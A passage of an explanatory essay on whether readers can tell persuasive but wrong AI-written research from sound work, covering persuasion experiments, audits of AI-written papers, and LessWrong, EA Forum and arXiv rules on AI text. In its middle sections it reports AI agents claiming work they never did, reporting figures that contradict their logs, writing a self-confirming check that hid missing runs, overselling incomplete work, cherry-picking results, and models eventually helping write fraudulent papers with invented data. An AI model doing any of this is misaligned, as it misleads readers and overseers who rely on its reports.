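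Invalid explanations supporting a false headline were less convincing than valid ones, with ratings 0.35 points lower. So people seem to notice when a reason fails to support a claim, or at least they respond as though they had. But when the system argued against a true headline, invalid explanations worked about as well as valid ones. Perhaps people need less of an argument to start doubting something than to start believing it. The experiment used only 28 headlines, so each comparison rests on a handful of explanations, and a few odd ones could have affected the result.

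The invalid explanations were also only about a sentence long, and the gap was easy to see. In the bee paragraph, the phrase "registers as bad" hides the gap, because the argument would be valid if the phrase kept the same meaning throughout. Readers have to notice that the meaning changes before they can see that the argument is invalid. Noticing bad logic also doesn't protect readers from a valid argument that starts from a false claim, or from an argument that leaves out opposing evidence.

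### Length and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell from an explanation whether a model's answer is right. The 301 participants read answers from three older models to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Few of them knew the subjects well enough to judge the answers for themselves.

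For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right answer a higher chance of being correct about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers, which participants never saw, ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time. Much of the information in these probabilities about the models' reliability was therefore missing from the text participants read.

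The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, including wrong answers, but were no better at telling right from wrong. In the political experiments, too, people responded to the amount of evidence and not to its accuracy. Even the long explanations were much shorter than a research post, and the effect may not keep growing over 6,000 words, since readers may get bored or suspicious.

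People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than with "I am sure". When this wording matched the model's internal probability, they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers set the wording by instructing the model, so it changed people's confidence whether or not it was accurate. An honest "I'm not sure that weighing heat against sugar involves feeling anything" would help readers of the bee paragraph, but an author could also mislead them by expressing doubt about minor points and stating the weak step firmly.

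### Knowledge and careful thinking

Participants who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were the best at resisting Jones and colleagues' advisers. The effect was modest, with people who scored one standard deviation higher about 4 points less likely to switch to the model's answer. Danry and colleagues gave participants three puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People who solved more of them were no better at resisting deceptive explanations. Enjoying effortful thinking and catching yourself before a hasty answer may be different traits, or one of the results may be a fluke.

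Readers' self-reported knowledge did not consistently protect them from persuasion. Jones and colleagues' participants were more accurate in subjects they said they knew, but no harder to persuade. In Danry and colleagues' study, people who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice tailored to the individual, found the reverse in an exploratory analysis, where people who rated their own expertise lower were easier to sway. The advice in that study influenced participants even though they noticed the tailoring and could be sceptical of parts of an argument.

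All three studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which reflect overconfidence as well as expertise. Only 3% of the self-ratings in Jones and colleagues' experiments were "advanced", so we can learn little about specialists from these results. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments by models shifted people's judgements of how plausible everyday claims were, even though everyone has some expertise in common sense. But people rarely have to defend that kind of expertise with reasons. A physicist who can say exactly why a claim about magnetic fields is wrong, as the commenter's friend could with *Solar Storms*, may be much harder to persuade. None of these experiments asked specialists to judge long arguments in their own field.

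### Training readers

Outside AI, training has the best record of protecting readers. Inoculation, a form of training, shows people weakened examples of a misleading technique so that they recognise it later, for instance through a game in which they play someone who spreads misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people. The analysis found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything, which a useful label would also have to do.

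However, recognising a technique doesn't always improve judgement. The same paper describes five other studies with 7,286 people. Lessons about emotional manipulation helped participants spot it, but they got better at telling true from false only if they also saw a reminder to think about accuracy.

*AI Watchdog* questions whether inoculation would work in conversations with AI, because most of the evidence comes from things like social media posts. That is less of a problem for research posts, which people also read rather than converse with. The bigger difference is that people learn to spot emotional language, which is visible on the page, whereas the bee paragraph is calm and goes wrong by changing the meaning of a phrase. An inoculation for research posts might give people short arguments in which a key phrase changes meaning and ask them to restate the conclusion using only what the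 experiments measured.

Lessons about AI have had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, with help from a model that tended to repeat their mistakes. Training in how to prompt the model reduced this repetition but didn't stop errors from spreading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), after a short workshop, middle-school students asked a model more follow-up questions when the first question had been vague. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a brief AI-literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT.

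These lessons are for people who are using a model. Readers of a finished post can't change the prompt, so the lessons might help authors more. An author who knows that models echo their users could ask for objections before publishing.

### Which defences carry over

Researchers have tested few of the eight reader defences directly on anything like a research post. The table gives the closest evidence on each.

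| Defence | Nearest evidence | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The author's record | Five short chats about questions with known answers | Yes, if readers learn which earlier claims were right; a good record also makes a later error more convincing |
| Quality of prose | None that separates style from content | Untested here |
| Visible effort | Explanations of up to about 115 words | Fails so far as readers judge effort by length |
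| Detail and citations | Political chats full of claims | Fails, since false details persuade as well as true ones |
| The chance to question the author | Chats in which models sometimes gave up false positions | Partly, for confident readers; a post offers this only in its comments |
| Checking claims | Short explanations with visible gaps in logic | Partly for logic; checking facts, alone or with AI help, needs separate tests |
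| The verdict of other readers | None | Untested here |
| Declining to be moved | A notice that disclosed the model's aim | Partly, though people may discount good arguments as well |

Other readers' votes and comments are the most important untested defence, because they are the main quality control on most forums. They could work well if a few knowledgeable readers find the flaw and others see their comments. But if most people vote after a quick read, and they all find longer posts more convincing, a high score would mostly show that the post was long.

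## What has been found in research written by AI

Research papers are very different from quiz answers and 200-word messages. Several groups have now examined complete papers and reports that AI wrote or helped to write, and they found many errors. But few of them also counted the errors in human papers, which is necessary for a fair comparison.

### Papers that contradict their own records

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write scientific papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own work in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed what a good follow-up would have to include. The agents could use the original paper, its code and its data, had no time limit, and could revise their work up to five times. Each agent wrote 15 papers, for a total of 135.

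No paper met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check for anything that would make a paper untrustworthy regardless of what it reported. GPT-6 Astra checked each paper against the agent's code and the logs of what that code had done. A paper could have several defects. The last column of the table is an inference from the kind of defect, because Lee and colleagues didn't test which defects readers could find.

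| Defect | Papers out of 135 | Visible in the finished paper? |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and its code don't match | 90 | No |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | No, unless the paper also contradicts itself |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 | No |
| The agent used its test data while developing the method | 23 | Rarely |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Often, to someone who knows the field |
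| Wrong results for the older method | 15 | Sometimes, by looking up the original paper |
| Results typed into the code instead of computed | 2 | No |

Someone who has only the paper can't see the three most common defects. For example, if a paper reports the average of ten runs but the logs show nine, a reader can't find the error without the logs. Most research posts come without logs, so their readers would miss these defects too. Readers can more easily catch bad references. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated system that produced 166 papers, asks reviewers to look for references that don't exist and for real papers that don't support the claim citing them, and any reader with an hour to spare can check for both.

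In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced by hand 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in Lee and colleagues' collection. They found 53 results without proper support, 47 of which were real figures from the wrong place. One paper gave the older method's score as the new method's. Another reported that a technique multiplied the size of a quantum circuit by 1.57, when the only 1.57 in the agent's files was a time in seconds. A hurried check can make matters worse, because simply searching the files for each figure would have found a match for at least 87% of the unsupported ones.

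The figure of 114 depends on how strict the checker is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, repeat the integrity check on 30 of the papers. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. If the two disagreed as often on the rest, about 84 of the 135 papers would fail instead of 114. A paper failed if it missed any one of roughly 18 criteria, so even a careful human author who met each criterion 95% of the time, with independent misses, would see about 60% of their papers fail. The AI papers missed about 20% of the criteria, compared with 5% for this hypothetical author, but Lee and colleagues didn't run the check on any human papers.

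Most of these criteria also concern whether a paper describes its own experiments correctly, so they would not cover an equivocation like the one in the bee paragraph. The closest category is misleading comparisons or conclusions, with 21 papers.

Better evidence about the arguments comes from the scientists, who reviewed AI follow-ups to their own papers. The AI judge confidently rated one paper's use of the literature as substantive because it included all the comparisons with earlier methods. The scientist who reviewed that paper agreed that the comparisons were there, but complained that it didn't explain how the earlier work motivated the new method. The bee paragraph has a similar gap. The scientists knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

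### Reports that oversell the work

The agents' working records show how some of these defects arose. Lee and colleagues read 64 of these records and found that the agent had been too easy on its own work in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four off the list of runs to start. It then wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished, but built it from the same list, so the program reported 41 runs out of 41. The agent relied on this result whenever it later reviewed its work, and the four experiments stayed missing.

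Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had described this kind of behaviour in his April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often skipped the parts they were most likely to get wrong, then gave a long list of what they had done, which implied that the work was complete. When he asked directly whether they had finished, they usually answered that they hadn't.

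In one case, a model built a set of test questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one step. When asked to show some of the data, the model displayed a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. It identified the flaw immediately when Greenblatt asked if there were any issues.

The write-ups also convinced other models. Greenblatt had AI reviewers check the work, and they sometimes reported success when the work had failed, occasionally even after he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Training for approval could explain this if it had taught models to look successful. Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is grading on hard-to-check tasks, though he calls this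 a guess. He doesn't think the models were deliberately lying.

His remark about conceptual work and writing may be the most worrying one for research posts. He says models often seem to hardly try on those tasks and come across as "just bullshitting", but he gives far less detail about this than about software.

This evidence is one expert's testimony, without a control group. Greenblatt gave the models harder and longer tasks than most people do and left them to work alone, which he thinks made the problems more common. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but he didn't count how often colleagues oversell their work. He also says he wrote the essay with more help from Claude than usual.

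Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, these problems would be greatly reduced on tasks equally hard for the models of the time, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. He thought similar problems would very likely persist where experts often disagree and where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.

Results from newer models partly support him. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, while the later Opus 5.5 failed on 11. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 9 and GPT-6 Astra on 4, and only one of GPT-6 Astra's papers reported work that the model hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have biased the results in its favor, but Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's models.

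These results come from computational science, where an agent can compare its paper with its own files, and may not apply to posts about animal minds. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests new models, found Claude Fable 5.2 very impressive in November, but wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, "which makes it harder to describe" them. If he is right, the errors readers could catch most easily are disappearing.

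### Research tasks graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on tasks its staff do, such as planning a research project or analysing data. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

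*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from the October round that is very close to a persuasive but wrong argument. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on the abilities of other models and set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

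A reader who checked the 22% against the data would have found it correct. To find the mistake, they would have had to ask why so many answers were missing and then look up the limit. A human researcher could easily make the same setup error, though many would check the settings before writing anything if 22% of answers came back empty.

Epoch also found selective reporting in its InnovationEval project. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that agents trained many nearly identical versions of a model, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. After the evaluators removed the selection that went beyond the rules, little of the claimed improvement was left. Human researchers have long been tempted to do the same, and it misleads readers just as badly when they do.

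Epoch's tests use a standard for what employees' work should be like, but they don't measure how often the reports that people publish fall below it. Flaws that don't mislead readers, such as a cluttered chart, also lower the score, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that 18% of the claims were wrong.

### Elaborate prose in preprints

The agents in these tests worked alone, whereas most AI text in research appears under the name of a person who used a model for part of the writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied this kind of writing in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), using 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. Together, these servers cover most of the natural and social sciences.

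Authors rarely said whether they had used AI, so the researchers had to infer it. They took abstracts from before 2023, when hardly anyone was writing with ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They compared the two versions to see which words the model used more often, then looked for the same pattern in later abstracts.

The researchers measured the complexity of the prose with a standard formula based on sentence and word length. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with signs of AI, those with more complex abstracts were less likely to have been published. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

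Unlike the others, this study has a human comparison group, and it supports the claim that readers can no longer use the quality of prose to screen out weak work. An editor who took elaborate writing as a sign of careful work would have been right slightly more often than not about the human papers but wrong about the AI-assisted ones. Complexity isn't quite the same as polish, though, since clear and simple prose can be polished but counts as less complex. The researchers found the same result for promotional language.

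The finding is also mildly reassuring, because reviewers rejected papers with elaborate AI prose more often, which suggests that the prose did not fool them. They may have noticed that the research was weak, or they may have recognised the style and disliked it, in which case some good papers suffered too. Authors with weaker results might also rely more on AI, so AI may not have made any paper worse. Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish causation.

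The method also misses authors who heavily edit a model's text, so some of the most careful users of AI probably ended up in the human group. All of the papers date from before July 2024, and today's models write very differently from GPT-3.5. Most importantly, publication shows that reviewers approved of a paper, not that the paper is right. A persuasive but wrong paper that got past them would count as a good one here.

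Researchers who started using AI also went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar researchers who didn't use it. The increase was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, for whom writing in English had probably been a bigger obstacle. If so, many of the extra papers may report real work that would otherwise have taken longer to appear.

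Authors who used AI also cited more books and slightly more recent work. However, the team counted only citations they could confirm were real and are studying invented ones separately, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

### Fraudulent papers on request

People can also ask a model to write a paper they know to be false. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, tested how 13 models respond. The requests ranged from an amateur's innocent question about where to post a theory of gravity to requests for help with fraud, such as writing a machine-learning paper with invented results.

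Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, a report first published by *Nature* in March 2026, describes how AI models responded to requests for help with research fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. When the user kept the conversation going with simple replies, every model eventually helped with at least some of the requests. The Claude models resisted fraud best, while Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. In one case, Grok 4 wrote a paper and supplied false data for it.

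Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4.6 used a stricter criterion, whether the model produced content usable for fraud. Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for Grok 3.

These figures call for some caution because Alemi works for Anthropic, whose models came out best, and Anthropic's AI assistant Claude Code designed and ran most of the exercise. Another model judged the answers, and it counted some replies as helpful that contained no paper but included information that could help a fraudster.

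The exercise shows that refusals can't be relied on to keep such papers out of circulation. It doesn't show that the papers would convince anyone, because no experts read them, and it has no human baseline. Dishonest researchers invented data long before they could ask a model to do it, but doing so now takes less effort. A fake paper can also mislead people who never read it. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates research misconduct, points out that invented data can distort later studies that pool many results. A careful writer might then cite the pooled figure in a research post in good faith.

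### AI papers that passed as good work

According to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI, was the first system to produce a manuscript that passed peer review. People who later audited the system's output found inflated claims, figures that contradicted one another, and results that the code didn't reproduce. They examined its output in general, so their findings don't show that the accepted manuscript was wrong. But the findings do suggest that one paper passing peer review is weak evidence that the system's next paper is sound.

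Other papers carry no notice that AI wrote them, and readers may find out only through an odd clue. 404 Media's *the ai ghosts contaminating academic publishing* describes research into the names that models give to imaginary people. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" especially often, so the researchers think it probably wrote papers listing her as an author. This is an inference about each paper, and real people have that name too. Brzozowski, one of the researchers, expects the clue to become less reliable as other models are trained on text full of these names.

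Cases like these show that a paper by AI can pass for a human one. They don't show how often a convincing AI paper is wrong, because knowing that AI wrote a paper isn't enough to judge its argument. They also include only the papers that somebody noticed, so they leave out any well-argued post whose author removed every trace of the model, whether its conclusion was true or false.

### AI results that held up

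AI has also had successes in research. It has helped to prove long-standing conjectures in mathematics, and computer programs can verify such proofs line by line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. On simpler work, Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate chart-making.

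These results are strong evidence that AI research isn't generally worthless, but they come from subjects where wrong answers tend to be found out. In mathematics, a model can produce a thousand bad proofs, and a checker will reject them all before anyone reads them. No such checker exists for arguments about insect suffering, so readers have to rely on their own judgement to spot the bad ones.

### How often human research is wrong

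Papers written by people contain many errors of the kind Lee and colleagues found. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used a program called statcheck to check psychology papers. The program recalculated about 250,000 p-values, which researchers use to judge whether a result could be due to chance. About half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match the other numbers reported with it. Most errors of this sort seem to be accidents.

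Lee and colleagues' own paper contains similar errors. They graded 135 submissions, but in places they write as if there were 105, the number seven agents would have produced. They also write that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only agent to pass any integrity checks, but their results table shows three that did. These errors look like leftovers from an earlier draft. They don't affect the main findings, but they fit the description "reported numbers contradict the records", the second most common defect in the AI papers.

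Statcheck's 50% and the 84% of AI papers that failed the integrity check don't show that AI is worse, because the two checks used different evidence. Statcheck looks only for inconsistent numbers in a paper's text, whereas GPT-6 Astra could read every log and line of code. Human authors rarely publish such complete records, so nobody knows how many of their papers would pass the same check. If a graduate student lost one run out of ten and forgot to correct the text, the error would be as hard to detect from the paper alone as an agent's.

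The closest thing to a direct comparison with human work is a project by Kirgis and others, described by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, in which agents worked on the same questions as two unpublished conference papers. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' versions and rejected both, finding the engineering competent but the scientific progress slight. This provides a human baseline of a sort, but it consists of only two papers, and the judges were comparing the agents' work with their own.

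Nobody has yet measured whether the flaws in AI research mislead readers more than human flaws do. The studies of complete papers show that agents working alone make many errors, most of which readers can't see in the finished text. They don't show how many errors people would make on the same task, or whether readers would catch a larger share of those errors.

Lee and colleagues could test this using much of what they already have. Their ten scientists could carry out some of the proposed follow-ups themselves and keep full records. The same judge could then check both sets of papers against their code and logs, while reviewers who didn't know who wrote each paper tried to find the defects from the papers alone. A similar test for research posts would be harder, because a post on whether bees suffer, for example, has no logs to check it against, and the graders would first have to agree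 on which arguments were bad.

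## What forums and archives now require, and what the rules have done

The people who run forums and preprint archives can't wait for such tests, because AI-written submissions already take up much of their moderators' time. LessWrong, the EA Forum and arXiv have each introduced or changed rules at least twice since the start of 2025. Nearly all these rules concern who wrote a text or how many one person submits, which moderators can check far more easily than whether an argument is sound.

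### A minute of work per 50 words

LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI writing in 2025, after its moderators noticed more and more posts and comments that looked AI-written. First-time writers could not use any AI text. Established users could have a model help with research or writing if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid typical AI-assistant style. An AI agent could post only with a human collaborator who vouched for the text, unless it had little-known information that it judged would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

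The bee paragraph has 92 words, so its author would have had to spend just under two minutes on it. A 6,000-word post would have required two hours. That is enough time to read a draft several times and edit it, which is what the moderators had in mind, but not enough to read many of the studies it relies on. The verification requirement is stricter, but it applies only to information, not to reasoning. An author who had looked up every bee experiment could honestly say they had verified the information, even though the equivocation remained.

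The rule made authors vouch for the text, which helped readers guard against wrong arguments by considering the author's record and questioning the author. It did less to help them judge the effort behind a post, since they can't see how long anyone spent on a draft.

In practice, the style requirement turned the rule into a near-ban on AI text. The moderators later admitted they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones. The rule was also easy to get around. One commenter pointed out in 2025 that an author could tell the model to avoid the usual AI style. A moderator wrote in the same discussion that AI submissions had become much harder to recognise within a month or two.

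### Marked blocks

In March 2026, LessWrong replaced this rule with one based on whether the text came from an AI. Users must now put AI text either in a marked block with the model's name at the top or in a labelled section that readers click to open.

| Text | Does it need marking? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote all of it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model substantially edited it | Yes |
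| A person wrote it and a model lightly edited it | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments that a model found or developed | No, unless the person copied whole phrases |
| Code | No |

The site's software already rejected new users' posts if an AI detector gave them too high a score. The moderators extended this to established users and said they would lower the threshold.

The moderators' reason was a version of the testimony argument. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, the author may have to answer that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't confident. The moderators added that models often change a text's meaning while editing it, by inserting qualifiers or swapping words, and that authors miss the changes because people tend to skim AI prose.

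The rule therefore lets readers assume that a person chose the words outside the blocks and can answer questions about them. But this works only if readers notice the blocks, and several commenters hadn't, because the blocks differed mainly in typeface. One reader nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule, having missed that Claude's part was in a block. A moderator replied that the design was deliberately subtle, so that curious readers could find out where a passage came from without a constant reminder.

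The exemption for research is a larger gap. Under the current rule, an author who took the bee argument from Claude and retold it in their own words would not need a block. One commenter cared more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about whether it had chosen the words. Another replied that relying on a model's bad information was ordinary bad research, like careless use of Google. The response was that people overestimate how reliable models are and so make more confident mistakes than before. In a separate comment, someone cited *Solar Storms* and suggested that authors should be able to defend each claim without a model's help.

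### The dispute over heavily edited posts

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule treated very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording along with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. On his reading, the rule would have required him to mark several of his most popular posts as AI output. He said he would in practice have broken the rule or published them elsewhere. He suggested a tag showing how much a model had contributed.

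A moderator answered that knowing a post was "50% AI written" would not help. Posts on the site often report experiences, such as being surprised by a result, and if a model made up the surprise, editing can't make it real. Nanda then proposed a different label, declaring that the author stood by the post as fully as if they had written it themselves. The moderator replied, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", especially as models become more persuasive. Asked whether only newcomers had this problem, the moderator said many well-regarded users had also got it wrong, less often than newcomers but still too frequently.

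This is a serious doubt about vouching, because a named person's promise is worth little if they can't tell whether they believe the text. It is consistent with Schwitzgebel's view that people readily accept a sentence already on the page. However, it is the moderator's impression from reading a great many submissions, and no published count supports it. The moderator also didn't explain how they knew that an author's declaration was mistaken.

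The two sides were closer than the rule suggested. The moderators said that dictation followed by light editing was fine, and offered to review more heavily edited posts before publication and waive the block if the author stood behind them. They also ran the four posts Nanda had linked through their detector, and each scored 0.0. The team member who reported those scores said that whether a post needs a block depends partly on a high score and partly on whether it "smells" like AI. Enforcement is therefore partly a test of style, so moderators could require a block for a post whose author believes every word but not for one whose author has barely read it.

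### Why the EA Forum gave up on disclosure

The EA Forum first relied on authors to report their own AI use. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), announced on 7 May, required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Tremlett and Francis decided against a ban because some authors find models very helpful for getting their ideas across and some readers don't mind the result. They also decided not to rely on votes alone, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a few bullet points' worth of ideas, or none.

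Their main concern was therefore filler, but a commenter, Guy Raveh, warned that companies, lobbyists or governments could use models to write convincing posts that serve their own interests.

The disclosure requirement lasted about eight weeks. Some authors added unnecessary notices when they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others posted low-effort AI text with a statement that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The LessWrong moderator distrusted this kind of promise, and these authors had a motive to make it, since Schilke and Reimann found that people trust an author less after a disclosure.

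Since 3 July, the forum has scanned every new post with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and labelled some as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators had already been using Pangram privately to decide whether a post needed a disclosure, and considered it remarkably accurate. They set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can dispute a label. They can also see it in advance by saving a draft, which is fair to them but lets anyone revise a post until the label disappears.

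Automatic labels have an advantage over disclosure because they don't depend on authors' honesty or self-knowledge. They help readers resist a post's argument or skip the post. The second effect is probably larger, because in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, an AI label hardly changed how much a message persuaded its readers. A label also doesn't give readers an author's track record to judge by or anyone to question.

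Brad West, a forum user, argued that labelling posts by who drafted the words misses people who repeat a model's bad reasoning in their own words, and labels people who check every step but let the model do the writing. Nick Laing replied that he wants to know when he is talking to a person, and that votes can sort good research from bad. Votes may well deal with filler, since readers can see when a post has nothing in it, but the bee paragraph would be a harder test.

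### What a detector can tell a reader

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), Elazar and Antoniak tested two detectors on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when almost nobody was writing papers with AI, so any paper a detector flagged was a false alarm. Pangram flagged none. The other detector, Alpha, uses the adjectives in a collection of papers to estimate what share of it is AI-written. It estimated 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers, when the true shares were about zero, so Elazar and Antoniak corrected its later estimates.

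The result for Pangram is encouraging, though the company gave the researchers free use of its software, and they tested it on formal papers rather than forum posts. The result also doesn't show how often Pangram misses AI text. Elazar and Antoniak couldn't measure that because nobody knows for certain who wrote what in recent papers. Pangram's verdict also depends on how much of a paper it scans. When they ran the full texts of 430 papers whose titles and abstracts Pangram had flagged, it flagged only 58% of them. Many of the other papers' authors may have used a model just for the abstract, or Pangram may have been wrong in one of the two scans.

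Even rare false alarms matter when rejection is automatic. LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026, by one commenter's count. If people had written all of them and the detector had wrongly flagged 1%, LessWrong would have rejected about five of them by mistake that month. On the EA Forum, the same mistake would give a post an unfair label, and its writer would have to email the moderators.

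Even a perfect detector would only identify whether AI wrote a post, not whether its argument is wrong. Readers could use it to decide which posts to discount, but not by how much. If someone rewrote the bee paragraph by hand and kept the phrase "registers as bad", the argument would be just as wrong despite a lower score. If Claude rewrote it to admit that the experiments don't show whether heat feels bad to a bee, the score would stay high even though the argument would now be sound.

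Posts without a label may also get more trust than they deserve, because the EA Forum's settings let some AI writing through.

### The complaint that labels punish good work

Before the March rule took effect, one LessWrong user argued that it would require people who use AI for research to do good work and then persuade readers to look at it despite the label. The user thought good research should be enough, and added that the people best at directing models may not be the ones with a reputation on the forum. The user also argued that nobody would spend weeks guiding a model through a difficult project if the result was treated the same as an essay from a one-line prompt. The user suggested judging posts by their content, or giving established members a kind of credit for AI work that they would lose if they repeatedly posted rubbish.

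A moderator replied by pointing to the site's public list of rejected posts and asking whether the forum would be better if it allowed unmarked AI text. The moderator also thought that models could not yet do useful alignment research without a lot of work, so having an expert check the results and either write them up or put their name to them would add little extra work.

The rejected posts are a good reason to screen submissions. If most AI submissions are bad, readers who skip them lose little on average. But the complaint was about how readers treat the rare good post once it carries a label, and the list doesn't show that. The user also counted only about 12 rejections for AI writing that moderators made by hand in six months. Software made nearly all the rest, so the list partly reflects what the detector picks up. The moderator's other argument depends on what models could do in early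 2026, so it gets weaker as they improve.

Labels may also change how people write. Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that the EA Forum's disclosure rule would lead authors to choose methods that avoided the notice, even if their posts got worse. Tremlett answered that the rule was partly meant to discourage AI drafting slightly, and expected that it would rarely make posts worse. But people writing in a second language may have to choose between using AI and publishing a post that few people finish reading. Elazar and Antoniak note that current detectors can't distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one it helped to write. A biologist who had Claude translate her careful essay could get the same label as someone who had Claude make up an essay.

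A fairer label would describe how the author checked the post as well as how it was written. The biologist could state that she read the three bee experiments and used Claude to translate her draft from Portuguese, which would give readers a reason to keep reading. But the EA Forum would then be relying on authors' honesty again, which it had just stopped doing.

### arXiv's limit on review papers

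arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, and its recent rules mainly protect its volunteer moderators. On 31 October 2025, it announced that it would accept review and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review papers summarise earlier research, and position papers argue for a view. According to The Decoder, moderators were facing a surge of reviews that were probably AI-generated and often had little original to say. arXiv described the change as not technically a new rule, because it had never officially accepted such papers and moderators had let them in at their discretion.

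This rule does the most to restore the judgment of other readers, because reviewers have to approve a paper before it appears. It also covers the papers that most resemble forum posts arguing for a conclusion. How much it helps depends on whether reviewers would notice a step like the one in the bee paragraph.

Elazar and Antoniak questioned whether the limit was aimed at the right papers. In 2025, Pangram flagged the abstracts of 43% of computer science review and position papers as AI-written, compared with 23% for other papers. But there are far more of the other papers, so they made up about 26,800 of the flagged papers, while reviews and position papers made up 4,800. The limit also affects some subjects far more than others. It covers about 60% of papers on safety research, about half of those in the Computers and Society category, and 2% of those in computer vision.

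Those numbers are good evidence that the limit can't do much about volume. They don't show how much of moderators' time the limit saves, because Elazar and Antoniak had data only on papers that arXiv posted, not on those it rejected.

Two later rules concern the author. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough, and in May arXiv announced one-year bans for submitting AI slop (Gault, 2026). Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, said that some of the rejected papers were "really really egregious" and that the penalties were meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying again and again (quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day).

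The risk of a ban gives authors something to lose, which helps make an author's record a useful guide for readers again. It works best against mistakes that anyone can prove, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. It does little to deter an author from changing the meaning of a word halfway through an argument, because that is harder to prove.

According to its director, Cohen (2026), the social science archive SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy.

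### Two papers a month

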